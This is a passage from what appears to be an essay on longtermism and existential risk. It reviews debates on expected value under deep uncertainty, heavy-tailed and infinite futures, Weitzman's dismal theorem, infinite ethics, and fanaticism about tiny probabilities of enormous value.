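Thorstad presents a simplified version of Christian Tarsney's model, in which the future is large but humanity never becomes completely safe. The simplified version compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is certain to produce 10,000 years of healthy life, about as much as good global health programmes can achieve. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it then settles space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and every star it reaches supports 5% as much welfare as the Earth does today. This continues until humanity goes extinct, and the chance of extinction is the same every year.

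The number of settled stars grows with the cube of the time since expansion began, because people are filling a sphere. The total value over all those years therefore grows with the fourth power of time, so halving the yearly risk makes the future about 16 times as valuable. Tarsney finds that the attempt to prevent extinction has the higher expected value if the yearly risk is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century. These figures imply that the $1 million raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years by only about two in 100 trillion.

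Thorstad doubts that settlers would move on so fast. He supposes that each new colony grows for a thousand years before overcrowding gives its people a reason to leave, and that the next star is five light years away. Humanity then spreads at 1/200 of the speed of light, 20 times slower than in Tarsney's version, and fills a volume 8,000 times smaller in the same time. The attempt to prevent extinction is then better than the sure benefit only if the risk is below about 0.145% per century, where the old break-even point was 1.3%. At 1.3%, Thorstad says the sure benefit is 500 times as valuable as the attempt, though his inputs give about 5,000.

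This is a serious objection if we know the risk is near 1%. But dividing the volume by 8,000 divides the break-even risk by only about nine, because the value of the future depends heavily on how long humanity lasts. If the risk were one in 10,000 per century, the attempt to prevent extinction would be about 40,000 times as valuable as the sure benefit, even if settlement were slow. Assumptions about the speed of settlement therefore matter much less than assumptions about risk.

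### Do smaller disasters destroy as much of the future?

Parfit's claim that killing the last 1% of people is far worse than killing the first 99% assumes that the survivors would recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether standard population models support this.

If governments care only about people alive now, and have already divided their spending so that an extra dollar on any risk saves the same number of current lives, a donor who also cares about future people should focus on preventing disasters that destroy a large share of the future for each current life they take. The measure of this is the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster would end or prevent, divided by the percentage of current lives it would take. For extinction, the ratio is 100/100 = 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and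 the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero. If it kills half of humanity and the population stays half as large as it would have been forever, the ratio is 50/50 = 1, and preventing this disaster is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land and food for each survivor, so people have larger families until the population returns to its old limit. Extinction is then uniquely bad. But if people aim for the family size that is normal in their culture, the survivors have no reason to have more children, and every disaster has a ratio of 1.

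A third model, the Barro-Becker model, includes two opposing effects. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they take time off to raise a child. With Alexandrie and Eden's figures, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill fewer than 13% of people. After larger disasters, the long-run loss is proportionally greater than the initial loss, and the ratio of long-run to initial loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these exact numbers.

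The argument is stronger for disasters that also destroy machines and buildings. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages and living standards needn't change. Economic models then don't predict larger families. If a war killed 99% of people and the population stayed 99% smaller forever, 99% of future lives would be lost. Killing the survivors too would lose only the remaining 1%, so the first loss would be much greater than the second, which is the opposite of Parfit's ranking.

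Alexandrie and Eden take this further with a calculation about bed nets. Suppose that for $45,000 we can save a life and add enough capital to keep the amount per person constant. Spending $100 then saves 0.0022 lives, and if the population stays larger by the same proportion for ever, the future gains

0.0022 × 10<sup>24</sup>/(8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 2.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> lives.

That is over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill expect from spending $100 on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden say we shouldn't take this figure literally, partly because it requires today's economic model of fertility to hold indefinitely.

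It also combines inconsistent assumptions. The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> lives is an estimate of how many people the available space and energy could support. If people eventually fill that space, resources will limit the population, as in the Malthusian model, and one more person alive today will make no lasting difference to its size. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that such futures could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely, because they contain the most lives. So their challenge is much stronger for someone who expects humanity to stay on Earth with low fertility than for someone who hopes it will fill the galaxy.

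Their method also treats each disaster as something we can prevent separately. In practice, a programme that detects new pathogens makes mild pandemics, terrible ones and lethal ones all less likely, so it would be hard to spend money on preventing only the disasters that kill 35% of people.

### The reply from optimistic scenarios

Thorstad's calculations show how little reducing risk is worth if later centuries stay dangerous or populations stay small. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that we aren't certain of either, and that the expected value depends mostly on scenarios in which the future is enormous, even if they are unlikely.

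Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with practically no risk of extinction, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. Suppose also that if we prevent a catastrophe now, there is only a 10% chance that nothing else destroys us before we reach it. The benefit of preventing the catastrophe is then about 100 times smaller than if safety were guaranteed. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same argument about population. If there is a 1% chance that our descendants will try to create as many happy lives as possible, we should divide the estimate by 100 again, which still leaves a huge number if the original was 10<sup>52</sup>.

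It seems hard to be confident that the risk will never fall. A constant risk of 20% per century would give humanity about one chance in five billion of lasting another 10,000 years. Someone might be 99% sure of that model but think there is a 1% chance that preventing a catastrophe now would secure Bostrom's billion years on Earth. They should then value a cut of 10<sup>−8</sup> in this century's risk at about a million lives, of which the constant-risk model contributes about 50.

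## What happens to expected value when the size of the future is deeply uncertain?

Expected value tells anyone who is unsure which model of the future is right to average over the models, and the average can be far from what they think most likely. Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. We give the remaining 1% to a time of perils, in which the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century afterwards. By the formulas given earlier, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, is worth 0.01 of a century if the risk is constant and 2,000 centuries if the danger soon passes. The expected value is

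0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 20 centuries.

The expected value of 20 centuries is an average over two models, not a forecast. We are 99% sure that the constant-risk model is right and the cut in risk is worth about one year, 2,000 times less than the average. If the time-of-perils model is right instead, the cut is worth 2,000 centuries, 100 times more than the average. That unlikely model accounts for all but about 0.05% of the expected value. For the constant-risk model to account for half, our credence in the time of perils would have to fall to about one in 200,000.

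Some disagreement about existential risk may come from people not averaging over different models of the future's size. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* quotes a paper reporting that some longtermists think the best longtermist projects are at most ten times as valuable as the best near-term ones, while others think the ratio is 10,000 or more. The essay suggests that people with low figures may be giving the result of their best-guess model. An average over all the models can be low only if those that predict enormous futures get almost no weight.

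Part 10 of *Epistemics*, a series on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, calls this kind of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". Anyone who makes it does need a reason for choosing 1% rather than something much smaller. With a credence of one in 10,000 in the time of perils, the cut is worth 0.21 centuries, and with one in a million it is worth 0.012 centuries. These values differ by a factor of nearly 20, yet few people could say what evidence would support one credence over the other. But one in a million is also a very confident claim, so a critic who chooses it needs a reason too.

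Averaging also favours long futures when we are sure that the risk is constant but don't know its level. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with the view of another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high. If the risk is 0.1%, humanity can expect about another 1,000 years, and if it is 0.01%, about 10,000. Someone who finds these two levels equally credible should expect 5,500 years, as if the risk were 0.018%. Averaging the risks first would give 0.055%, which implies only about 1,800 years.

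### Risk, stakes and influence

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make and gives an expected loss that is far too large. Suppose the risk is either 20% or 0.01% in every century, and we think the two are equally likely. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last 5 centuries in the first case or 10,000 in the second. The average risk is about 10% and the average future is about 5,000 centuries, so multiplying them gives an expected loss from extinction this century of about 500 centuries.

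The correct expected loss is 1 century, whether the risk is 20% (0.2 × 5 = 1) or 0.01% (0.0001 × 10,000 = 1). The product of the averages is 500 times too large because it combines the high risk from one model with the long future from the other.

Thorstad makes this objection to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the number of biological catastrophes and the number of lives at stake separately and then multiplied them. He says we must model the two together because risky futures hold fewer expected lives. A high risk today can still go with a very long future, as it does in a time of perils, which is why that model dominated the first example. We therefore have to multiply the two quantities within each model before averaging across models.

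The same footnote says that the quantity to estimate is the expected cost per year of life. But someone who maximises expected value needs the cost divided by the expected number of years, which can be much lower. For example, if $1 billion is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or a million, the cost per life is either $1 million or $1,000, averaging about $500,000. But the expected number of lives saved is also about 500,000, so the cost divided by that number is about $2,000 per life.

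How much we can influence the risk may also depend on which model is true. In the first example, a given amount of money cut this century's risk by 1% of its level in both models. Suppose instead that the danger in a time of perils is one that money hardly affects, so the same spending cuts the risk by only 0.01% of its level in that model. The expected value then falls from 20 centuries to 0.21, but multiplying the average cut by the average stakes would still give nearly 20, because the average cut is almost unchanged. People alive now may instead have unusual influence in just those cases where the future is longest, for example if an advanced AI will soon determine whether the danger ends.

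The number of people alive at a time is also connected to risk. When Thorstad recalculates Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the Milky Way with a risk of 20% per century, he gets 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> expected lives. For simplicity, he assumes that the population is spread evenly over time, and notes that this can only help the longtermist. It raises the estimate enormously, because settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need hundreds of thousands of years to fill the galaxy, and at that level of risk the chance of lasting even 100,000 years is about one in 10<sup>97</sup>. At a constant 20% risk, nearly all the expected lives are the 40 billion on Earth.

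### When larger futures aren't unlikely enough

With only two models, the average is a definite number, but with many possible sizes for the future, it may depend on where we stop counting.

Suppose the future will contain 10<sup>10</sup> lives, or 10<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>12</sup>, and so on, and that each size is a tenth as likely as the one before. The probabilities are then 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. The smallest future contributes 0.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 9 billion expected lives. The next contributes 0.09 × 10<sup>11</sup>, which is also 9 billion, and every larger future contributes the same amount. The table shows the expected number of lives for this case and two others if we ignore futures larger than each of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates in turn, which are for the Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way, and a Milky Way full of digital minds.

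| A future ten times larger is | Stop at 10<sup>14</sup> | Stop at 10<sup>27</sup> | Stop at 10<sup>36</sup> | Stop at 10<sup>45</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times less likely | 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 10 times less likely | 4.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
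| 5 times less likely | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

In every row, the chance that the future holds only ten billion lives is at least 80%. If each tenfold increase in the number of lives is 20 times less likely, the largest futures barely affect the average. If it is ten times less likely, the average keeps growing as the limit on the future's size rises, but slowly. Raising the limit by 31 orders of magnitude only multiplies the average by seven. If it is five times less likely, the average depends almost entirely on the limit. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

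The credences people state in this debate often imply a heavier tail than any in the table. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum of 10<sup>24</sup> expected lives requires only a 0.1% chance of filling the Solar System. A full Solar System would hold 10<sup>13</sup> times as many lives as their Earth scenario. If it is about 1,000 times less likely than that scenario, the probability falls on average by a factor of only 1.7 for each tenfold increase in the number of lives.

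If there is no largest future, the average in the bottom two rows is infinite. Daniel Bernoulli discussed a similar case, the St Petersburg game, in the eighteenth century. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if this happens on the first toss, £4 if on the second, £8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize is twice the last and half as likely, so each adds £1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet the game pays £2 half the time, and it never pays an infinite amount. If the casino can pay at most £1.1 trillion, or 2<sup>40</sup> pounds, the expected value falls to £41.

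Bentham's Bulldog thinks the expected value of reducing existential risk is clearly infinite. If so, it is hard to use for comparing options. A programme that cuts the risk by ten percentage points and one that cuts it by a billionth of a point would both have infinite expected value, so comparing the two totals would give us no reason to prefer the first. Anything else with a chance of affecting the long-run future, including bed nets, might have infinite expected value too.

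If the future could be enormously bad as well as enormously good, its expected value may be undefined. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004, the possible outcomes alternate between gains and losses and contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in this order, they sum to about 0.69. If we instead add two losses after every gain, they sum to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value, finite or infinite.

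### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have had a long argument about heavy tails in the case of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now, when warming might have made everyone much poorer. His argument goes roughly like this:

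1. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. With a common estimate of risk aversion, 2, someone who has a tenth of today's consumption values it 100 times as much as we do.
2. If the growth of consumption follows a normal distribution and we know how spread out it is, extreme poverty is so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite.
3. But we don't know the spread, and have to estimate it from limited data. Allowing for the chance that it is much wider than the data suggest gives a distribution with a heavier tail.
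4. As we consider worse and worse disasters, their probability now falls more slowly than the value of the extra unit rises. The average is therefore infinite, however much data we have collected.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He bases it on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If people value their survival at 100 times their yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of what we consume today. If they value it at 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption at the minimum is then worth 10,000 times what it is worth to us in the first case, and a million times in the second. So a one-in-10,000 chance of falling that far adds 1 unit or 100 units, respectively, to what we should give up now for an extra unit later, before any discounting for time. The "dismal theorem"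 is that this amount grows without limit as the assumed value of survival rises.

Weitzman thinks the objection that infinities are illegitimate misses the point. Anyone can remove the infinity by imposing a limit, but the result is still a large number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. He also thinks that, all else equal, the less we know about the probability of an extreme disaster, the more it should worry us, which reverses the usual attitude to speculative risks. His own guesses, which he called "unbelievably crude", were a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

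Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal but denies that they usually overwhelm everything else. To test whether they do, suppose we are deciding how far from a fault line people may build, and planning for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year gives a distance of 100 metres. We then include rarer earthquakes, with a chance of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance soon settles, we can stop adding rarer earthquakes. The dismal theorem describes a case in which the distance keeps growing without settling, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000.

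He argues that this case requires very strong assumptions. One is that having almost nothing is infinitely bad. If that were true, we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. But real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also thinks we know enough to put a limit on how much warming is possible. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record carbon dioxide and temperature over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the correlation between the two exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore uses it to set an upper limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated a limit of this kind and argued that we know so little about the damage at such temperatures that losses would still be practically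 unlimited.

Nordhaus estimated how heavy the tail of economic disasters is, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He found that the probability of output falling to a small share of its earlier level shrinks roughly as a power of that share. His estimates of the power range from about 2.3 to 4.5, with the lower ones coming from the largest disasters. He says that with a power of 3, the dismal theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

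He seems to have used two definitions of the power. If the chance of falling below a share *c* of earlier output is proportional to *c*<sup>3</sup>, a risk aversion of 3 is enough to make the average infinite. With a power of 2.3, a risk aversion of 2.3 is enough, which isn't far above Weitzman's 2. The estimates for the largest disasters are also uncertain, and the most extreme observations in his main sample all come from Liberia. The history of single countries may be a poor guide to a global collapse, since Liberia could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them.

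A better objection is that the theorem doesn't model any policy. Suppose the expected loss from asteroids is infinite, but only because of the worst ones, which no defence could stop. Those asteroids make no difference to what we should build. A decision should depend on how much each option changes the outcome, and the expected change may be finite even when the total expected loss is infinite. Weitzman (2011) later said that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

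In Weitzman's model, the infinity comes from how bad it would be to have almost nothing, and Nordhaus can remove it by making that loss finite. The number of future lives is a different source of infinity, because on the total view, the loss from extinction has no limit unless there is a limit to how many people could otherwise have lived.

### What could make the average finite?

The most natural limit is physical. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that the effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. As far as we know, then, we can affect only a finite amount of life. This would make the expected value finite, but perhaps still not useful. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the average at a limit of 10<sup>45</sup> lives is about 500 times the average at 10<sup>36</sup>,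 and we can't learn from physics whether digital minds will exist or whether they will count. We also can't be certain that the limit is real. Some physicists have suggested that one universe can give rise to others, or that a computer could perform infinitely many steps in a finite time. If we assign any probability above zero to our survival making an infinite number of good lives possible, the expected value becomes infinite again.

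Another approach treats an enormous estimate as weak evidence and combines it with our prior beliefs. Suppose someone calculates that a project does ten billion times as much good as an ordinary charity, and such calculations are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Suppose also that we began by thinking most projects are within a factor of ten of an ordinary charity, with a normal distribution over orders of magnitude. Our updated median should then be halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, at 100,000 times as much good as an ordinary charity. The expected value is higher, at about 400,000 times, because the remaining uncertainty includes some much larger values.

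This adjustment is just Bayesian reasoning, and people who make large estimates often leave it out. But the result depends as much on the shape of the prior as on the calculation. With a prior in which a project ten times better is ten times less likely, the same evidence gives an expected value of about 700 million. Weitzman similarly notes in a footnote that his average is finite if the prior probability of extreme values falls fast enough, but that its size then depends critically on what we assumed.

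It isn't clear which prior suits existential risk. We have no record of how well past attempts to prevent extinction worked, and ordinary charities may be a poor guide because none of them tried to affect 10<sup>14</sup> lives. A sceptic could reply that this lack of evidence is a reason to doubt our influence rather than the size of the future. We have good evidence that the galaxy is large, but hardly any that a given grant changes our chance of settling it.

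We could also ignore futures that are improbable enough. In the bottom row of the table, a future ten times larger is five times less likely. If we stop once the chance of a future at least that large drops below one in a million, the expected number of lives is about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. If we stop at one in a billion, it is about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 16 times as many. This cutoff makes the expected number finite, but the result depends on a threshold that seems arbitrary. Whether it is ever rational to ignore small probabilities is a further question.

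Sometimes we don't need to choose a limit. If two programmes affect the same dangers and cost the same, but one cuts this century's risk by twice as much, that one is better whether the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> lives or 10<sup>45</sup>. The limit matters when we compare programmes whose benefits come from different scenarios, such as asteroid defence and bed nets. We can then apply Nordhaus's test and see whether the ranking changes as we include larger futures.

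If it does, the most useful thing to report is which scenario is responsible. In the first example, reporting "0.01 centuries if the risk is constant and 2,000 if it soon falls, with a 1% chance of the latter" instead of "twenty centuries" lets readers substitute their own credence. If the same money could otherwise do good worth a tenth of a century, reducing the risk has the higher expected value as long as one's credence in the time of perils is above about one in 22,000. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model that Thorstad and Ord used, letting the level of risk, the growth of value and the persistence of our efforts vary, to find when reducing existential risk should be a global priority. Readers still have to decide what credence to have, but two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a million may find that they agree about almost everything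 except the chance of one scenario.

### Infinite worlds

In the cases so far, each possible future had a finite value, even when the average across futures did not. But the universe may be infinite. A leading theory of its early expansion implies that it contains infinitely many near-copies of everything on Earth. If so, it already holds infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. *Infinite ethics* (Bostrom, 2016) explains that this is a problem for anyone who adds up value, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. It therefore appears that saving a life, or preventing human extinction, can't make the world better.

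Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that we should compare two worlds by adding up the differences in each person's welfare, instead of comparing the worlds' totals. Suppose one world gives its inhabitants welfare of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on forever, and another gives the same people 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Both totals are infinite. But the first person is worse off by 1 in the first world, the next two are better off by 1 each, and everyone else has the same welfare in both. The differences add up to 1, so the first world is better. Nearly every serious proposal for ranking infinite worlds ranks them this way when the sum of the differences is the same in whatever order we add them.

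Much the same method works under uncertainty. For each possible person, we compare the chances of each level of welfare under the two options, and ignore everyone whose chances are the same. If our choices affect only the finite region that light can reach before the universe runs down, we can calculate as though nothing else existed. We can do this even if some of our effects last forever. On some versions of current cosmology, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains long after ordinary life has ended, and what we do now may change which ones appear. But we have no idea how, so the chances for each possible brain are the same whatever we choose, and we can ignore those brains.

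Problems arise when we can predictably affect infinitely many people. If humanity survives, our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinite computations, so reducing the risk of extinction makes it slightly more likely that infinitely many people will exist. If all of them would have good lives, the comparison is easy. A 51% chance of such a population is infinitely better than a 50% chance, so the difference outweighs any finite benefit. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this would strengthen the case for longtermism.

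But an infinite population would probably include infinitely many bad lives too. Suppose its members alternate between welfare 1 and −1. Raising the chance that they exist by one percentage point then contributes 0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and so on. If we add these terms in order, the running total switches between 0.01 and 0 forever. If we instead take two good lives for every bad one, it grows without limit, and if we take two bad lives for every good one, it falls without limit. The result depends on the order in which we count the lives, so comparing differences gives no answer.

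A similar problem arises if the population will exist anyway and we can only influence its institutions. Suppose that under one set of institutions people alternate between welfare 2 and 6, and under another between 3 and 4. The first seems better if we pair neighbours, since in each pair one person loses 1 and the other gains 2. But there are infinitely many losers, so we could equally match each person who gains 2 with three people who lose 1, and conclude that the first is worse. We could avoid this by comparing total welfare within larger and larger regions of space and time, but it is odd for the value of people's lives to depend on how they are arranged.

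No theory can avoid every difficulty with infinite worlds. It seems reasonable that a world is better if everyone in it is better off, and that it makes no difference if a finite number of people swap levels of welfare. Mathematicians have proved that any ranking of infinite worlds that respects both principles either leaves some worlds unranked or can't be written down explicitly. Giving up the total view doesn't help much, because average, prioritarian and egalitarian views face problems that are just as hard. Giving less weight to later generations would make an infinite future manageable, but not a universe that is infinite in space.

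Tarsney and Wilkinson still find the total view more plausible than the alternatives, and hope that the right extension of it will leave few real choices unranked. Choosing what to have for breakfast probably doesn't change the chance of an infinite population, so the simple method of comparing differences can rank the options. Decisions about extinction are harder because they slightly affect that chance. Someone willing to disregard hypotheses as improbable as man-made universes could go back to comparing finite futures.

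## Should a tiny chance of an enormous future outweigh a sure benefit?

Whether we may ignore a possibility because it is very unlikely also matters for finite futures. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a charity with a 10<sup>−26</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>27</sup> people. By expected value, it is ten times as good as a charity that saves one person for certain. But if we choose it, that one person dies and almost certainly nobody is saved.

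Fanaticism is the thesis that any chance, however small, can outweigh a sure benefit if the prize is large enough. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, states it as a requirement of rationality. On this version, for any good outcome, any worse outcome and any probability above zero, there is some prize so good that we should prefer a gamble with that probability of winning it, and the worse outcome if we lose, to the good outcome for certain. Anti-fanaticism instead requires that for some good outcome, some worse outcome and some probability above zero, we prefer the good outcome for certain, however large the prize. One can reject both, because rationality might require neither preference.

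To show how demanding fanaticism is, Tarsney imagines a choice. We can guarantee all sentient life on Earth hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness, or we can take a gamble that has a one-in-a-googol (10<sup>−100</sup>) chance of an even better future and otherwise kills everything at once. Fanaticism implies that we have to gamble if the better future is good enough. Maximizing expected value leads to the same conclusion if there is no limit to how good a future can be. On the total view, for instance, if the guaranteed future holds 10<sup>16</sup> good lives, we should gamble when the better future holds more than 10<sup>116</sup> equally good lives.

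Hardly anyone finds this conclusion easy to believe. But giving up expected value isn't enough to avoid it, because it also follows from assumptions that look much weaker.

### Ten thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.998, and keeps offering trades that each multiply the prize by 10 and the chance of winning by 0.999.

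| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> | 0.0045% |

Every trade seems to be an improvement, yet after 10,000 of them the person will almost certainly die that night. About 230,000 trades would bring the chance down to one in a googol. The exact numbers don't matter, and the prizes could equally be good lives or centuries of civilisation. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that we have to accept one of three things:

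- **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point we should refuse to give up a tiny part of our chance of winning, even if the prize would grow by as much as we like.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

They find all three hard to accept, and say least about the third. Timidity looks worse in their second argument than in the first, where stopping after ten trades may seem the obvious choice because it leaves a 99% chance of ten billion years. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 people. We could change the prize so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. A second change could make 99% of wins save 100,000 people and the other 1% save 998. After 1,000 such changes,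 99% of wins save 10<sup>1,003</sup> people and 1% save nobody. If every change is an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. To reject that conclusion, a timid person has to object to at least one of the changes, even though each makes 99% of wins save ten times as many people and the other 1% save just one fewer.

### People we can't affect

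*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that a tiny chance of an enormous future can outweigh a sure benefit, however reckless that seems. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will save one life, or on research that has a tiny chance of letting blissful lives continue forever in the distant future. He thinks our reluctance to fund the research deserves little weight, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

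He also has arguments that use stochastic dominance instead of a long series of trades. This principle holds in nearly every theory of choice. One option dominates another, and is therefore better, if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

Suppose we can either create one good life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. There is also a planet 500 light years away that we can't affect. It has a 10% chance of holding no good lives, and a 9% chance of holding each number from one to ten. Suppose our gamble pays off if and only if the planet has no good lives. The table shows the chance of each total number of good lives, counting both places.

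| Total good lives | If we take the sure thing | If we gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it dominates. If events on the distant planet are irrelevant to our choice, the gamble must also be better when we consider it alone. We can build the same kind of example for any chance of winning, however small, if the prize is large enough. We therefore reach fanaticism without assuming that we should maximize expected value.

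We could resist this argument by saying that distant lives do matter to our choice, but that brings back the Egyptology objection to the average view. Wilkinson adds what he calls the Indology objection. Suppose someone knows they would prefer the sure thing if they learned how many good lives the planet holds, whatever the number. They still prefer the gamble, only because they don't know the number. Both objections assume the total view, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper.

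### A gamble better than any of its prizes

Fanatics run into trouble when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes, like the St Petersburg game described earlier. Beckstead and Thomas show how to build a similar game for any fanatic, including one who doesn't maximise expected value. For any first prize, there must be a second so good that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. The game gives a half chance of the second prize, a quarter chance of the third, and so on. The fanatic must think this game is better than every prize it could give, so whatever they win, they would rather give it back and play again.

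Tarsney shows how this preference can defeat itself. Suppose the fanatic has to choose between two tickets that depend on the same coin. The first always gives a prize one place higher on the list than the standard game would, and the second always gives a prize two places higher. But anyone who takes the second ticket can, after seeing what they have won, exchange it for a standard game with a new coin. The fanatic knows that they will make this exchange whatever they win, so for them the second ticket amounts to the standard game. They therefore take the first ticket, which is better than the standard game. Yet they would have done better, however the coin landed, if they had taken the second ticket and kept the prize.

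A fanatic could reply that nobody will ever face such a game, or that people who can't bind their future selves sometimes do badly even when their reasoning is sound. Tarsney says he would be open to the second reply if the arguments for fanaticism convinced him.

They don't, partly because of a problem set out in Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Wilkinson's argument combined dominance with the claim that distant lives are irrelevant. Russell, using earlier results by other researchers, shows that these principles contradict each other in infinite games. Suppose game W is a St Petersburg game whose prizes are two new lives, four, eight and so on. Game X has the same chances of creating one life fewer each time (one, three, seven and so on). W dominates X, so if distant lives are irrelevant, two W games, one here and one on a distant planet, must be better than two X games.

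Now suppose a single coin settles both W games, and an extra coin links the X games. If the extra coin lands heads, the X game here creates one life, and the X game on the planet creates twice as many lives as a W game would have, minus one. If it lands tails, the two X games swap these outcomes. Each X game alone still has a half chance of creating one life, a quarter chance of creating three, and so on. But together they always create exactly as many lives as the two W games. So the pair of W games is both better than the pair of X games and equally good.

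One can avoid the contradiction by saying that distant lives are irrelevant only when a gamble has finitely many outcomes. This weaker principle still supports fanaticism, but it is less appealing. The reason for ignoring the distant planet was that we can't affect it, and that is true however many outcomes a gamble has. Russell doesn't claim to have settled whether fanaticism is true.

Tarsney thinks distant lives can matter even in finite cases. Suppose a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and we can build only one of two spaceships. The first works only if one theory of physics is true, the second only if a rival theory is true, and the theories are equally likely. The first theory also implies that the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, while the second implies that we are almost certainly alone. Tarsney thinks it is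 reasonable to build the second ship, because some civilisation will then probably flourish whichever theory is true, whereas building the first leaves a 50% chance that the universe will be empty for ever. Many people would share this preference, though it depends on civilisations we will never meet.

Barrett likewise thinks we can safely reject fanaticism (*In Defence of Moderation*). He argues that some of the arguments for it count only against implausible versions of the moderate view, while others raise problems that fanatics face too.

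Fanaticism also makes it hard to resist Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of eternal life in heaven outweighs every finite reward. If a large enough finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize must do so too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and can either build an excellent but finite utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. Fanatics would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and might never stop. In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", the prize is finite. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back with an astronomically large reward. If you maximize expected value, it seems you should hand over the wallet.

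### The price of a ceiling

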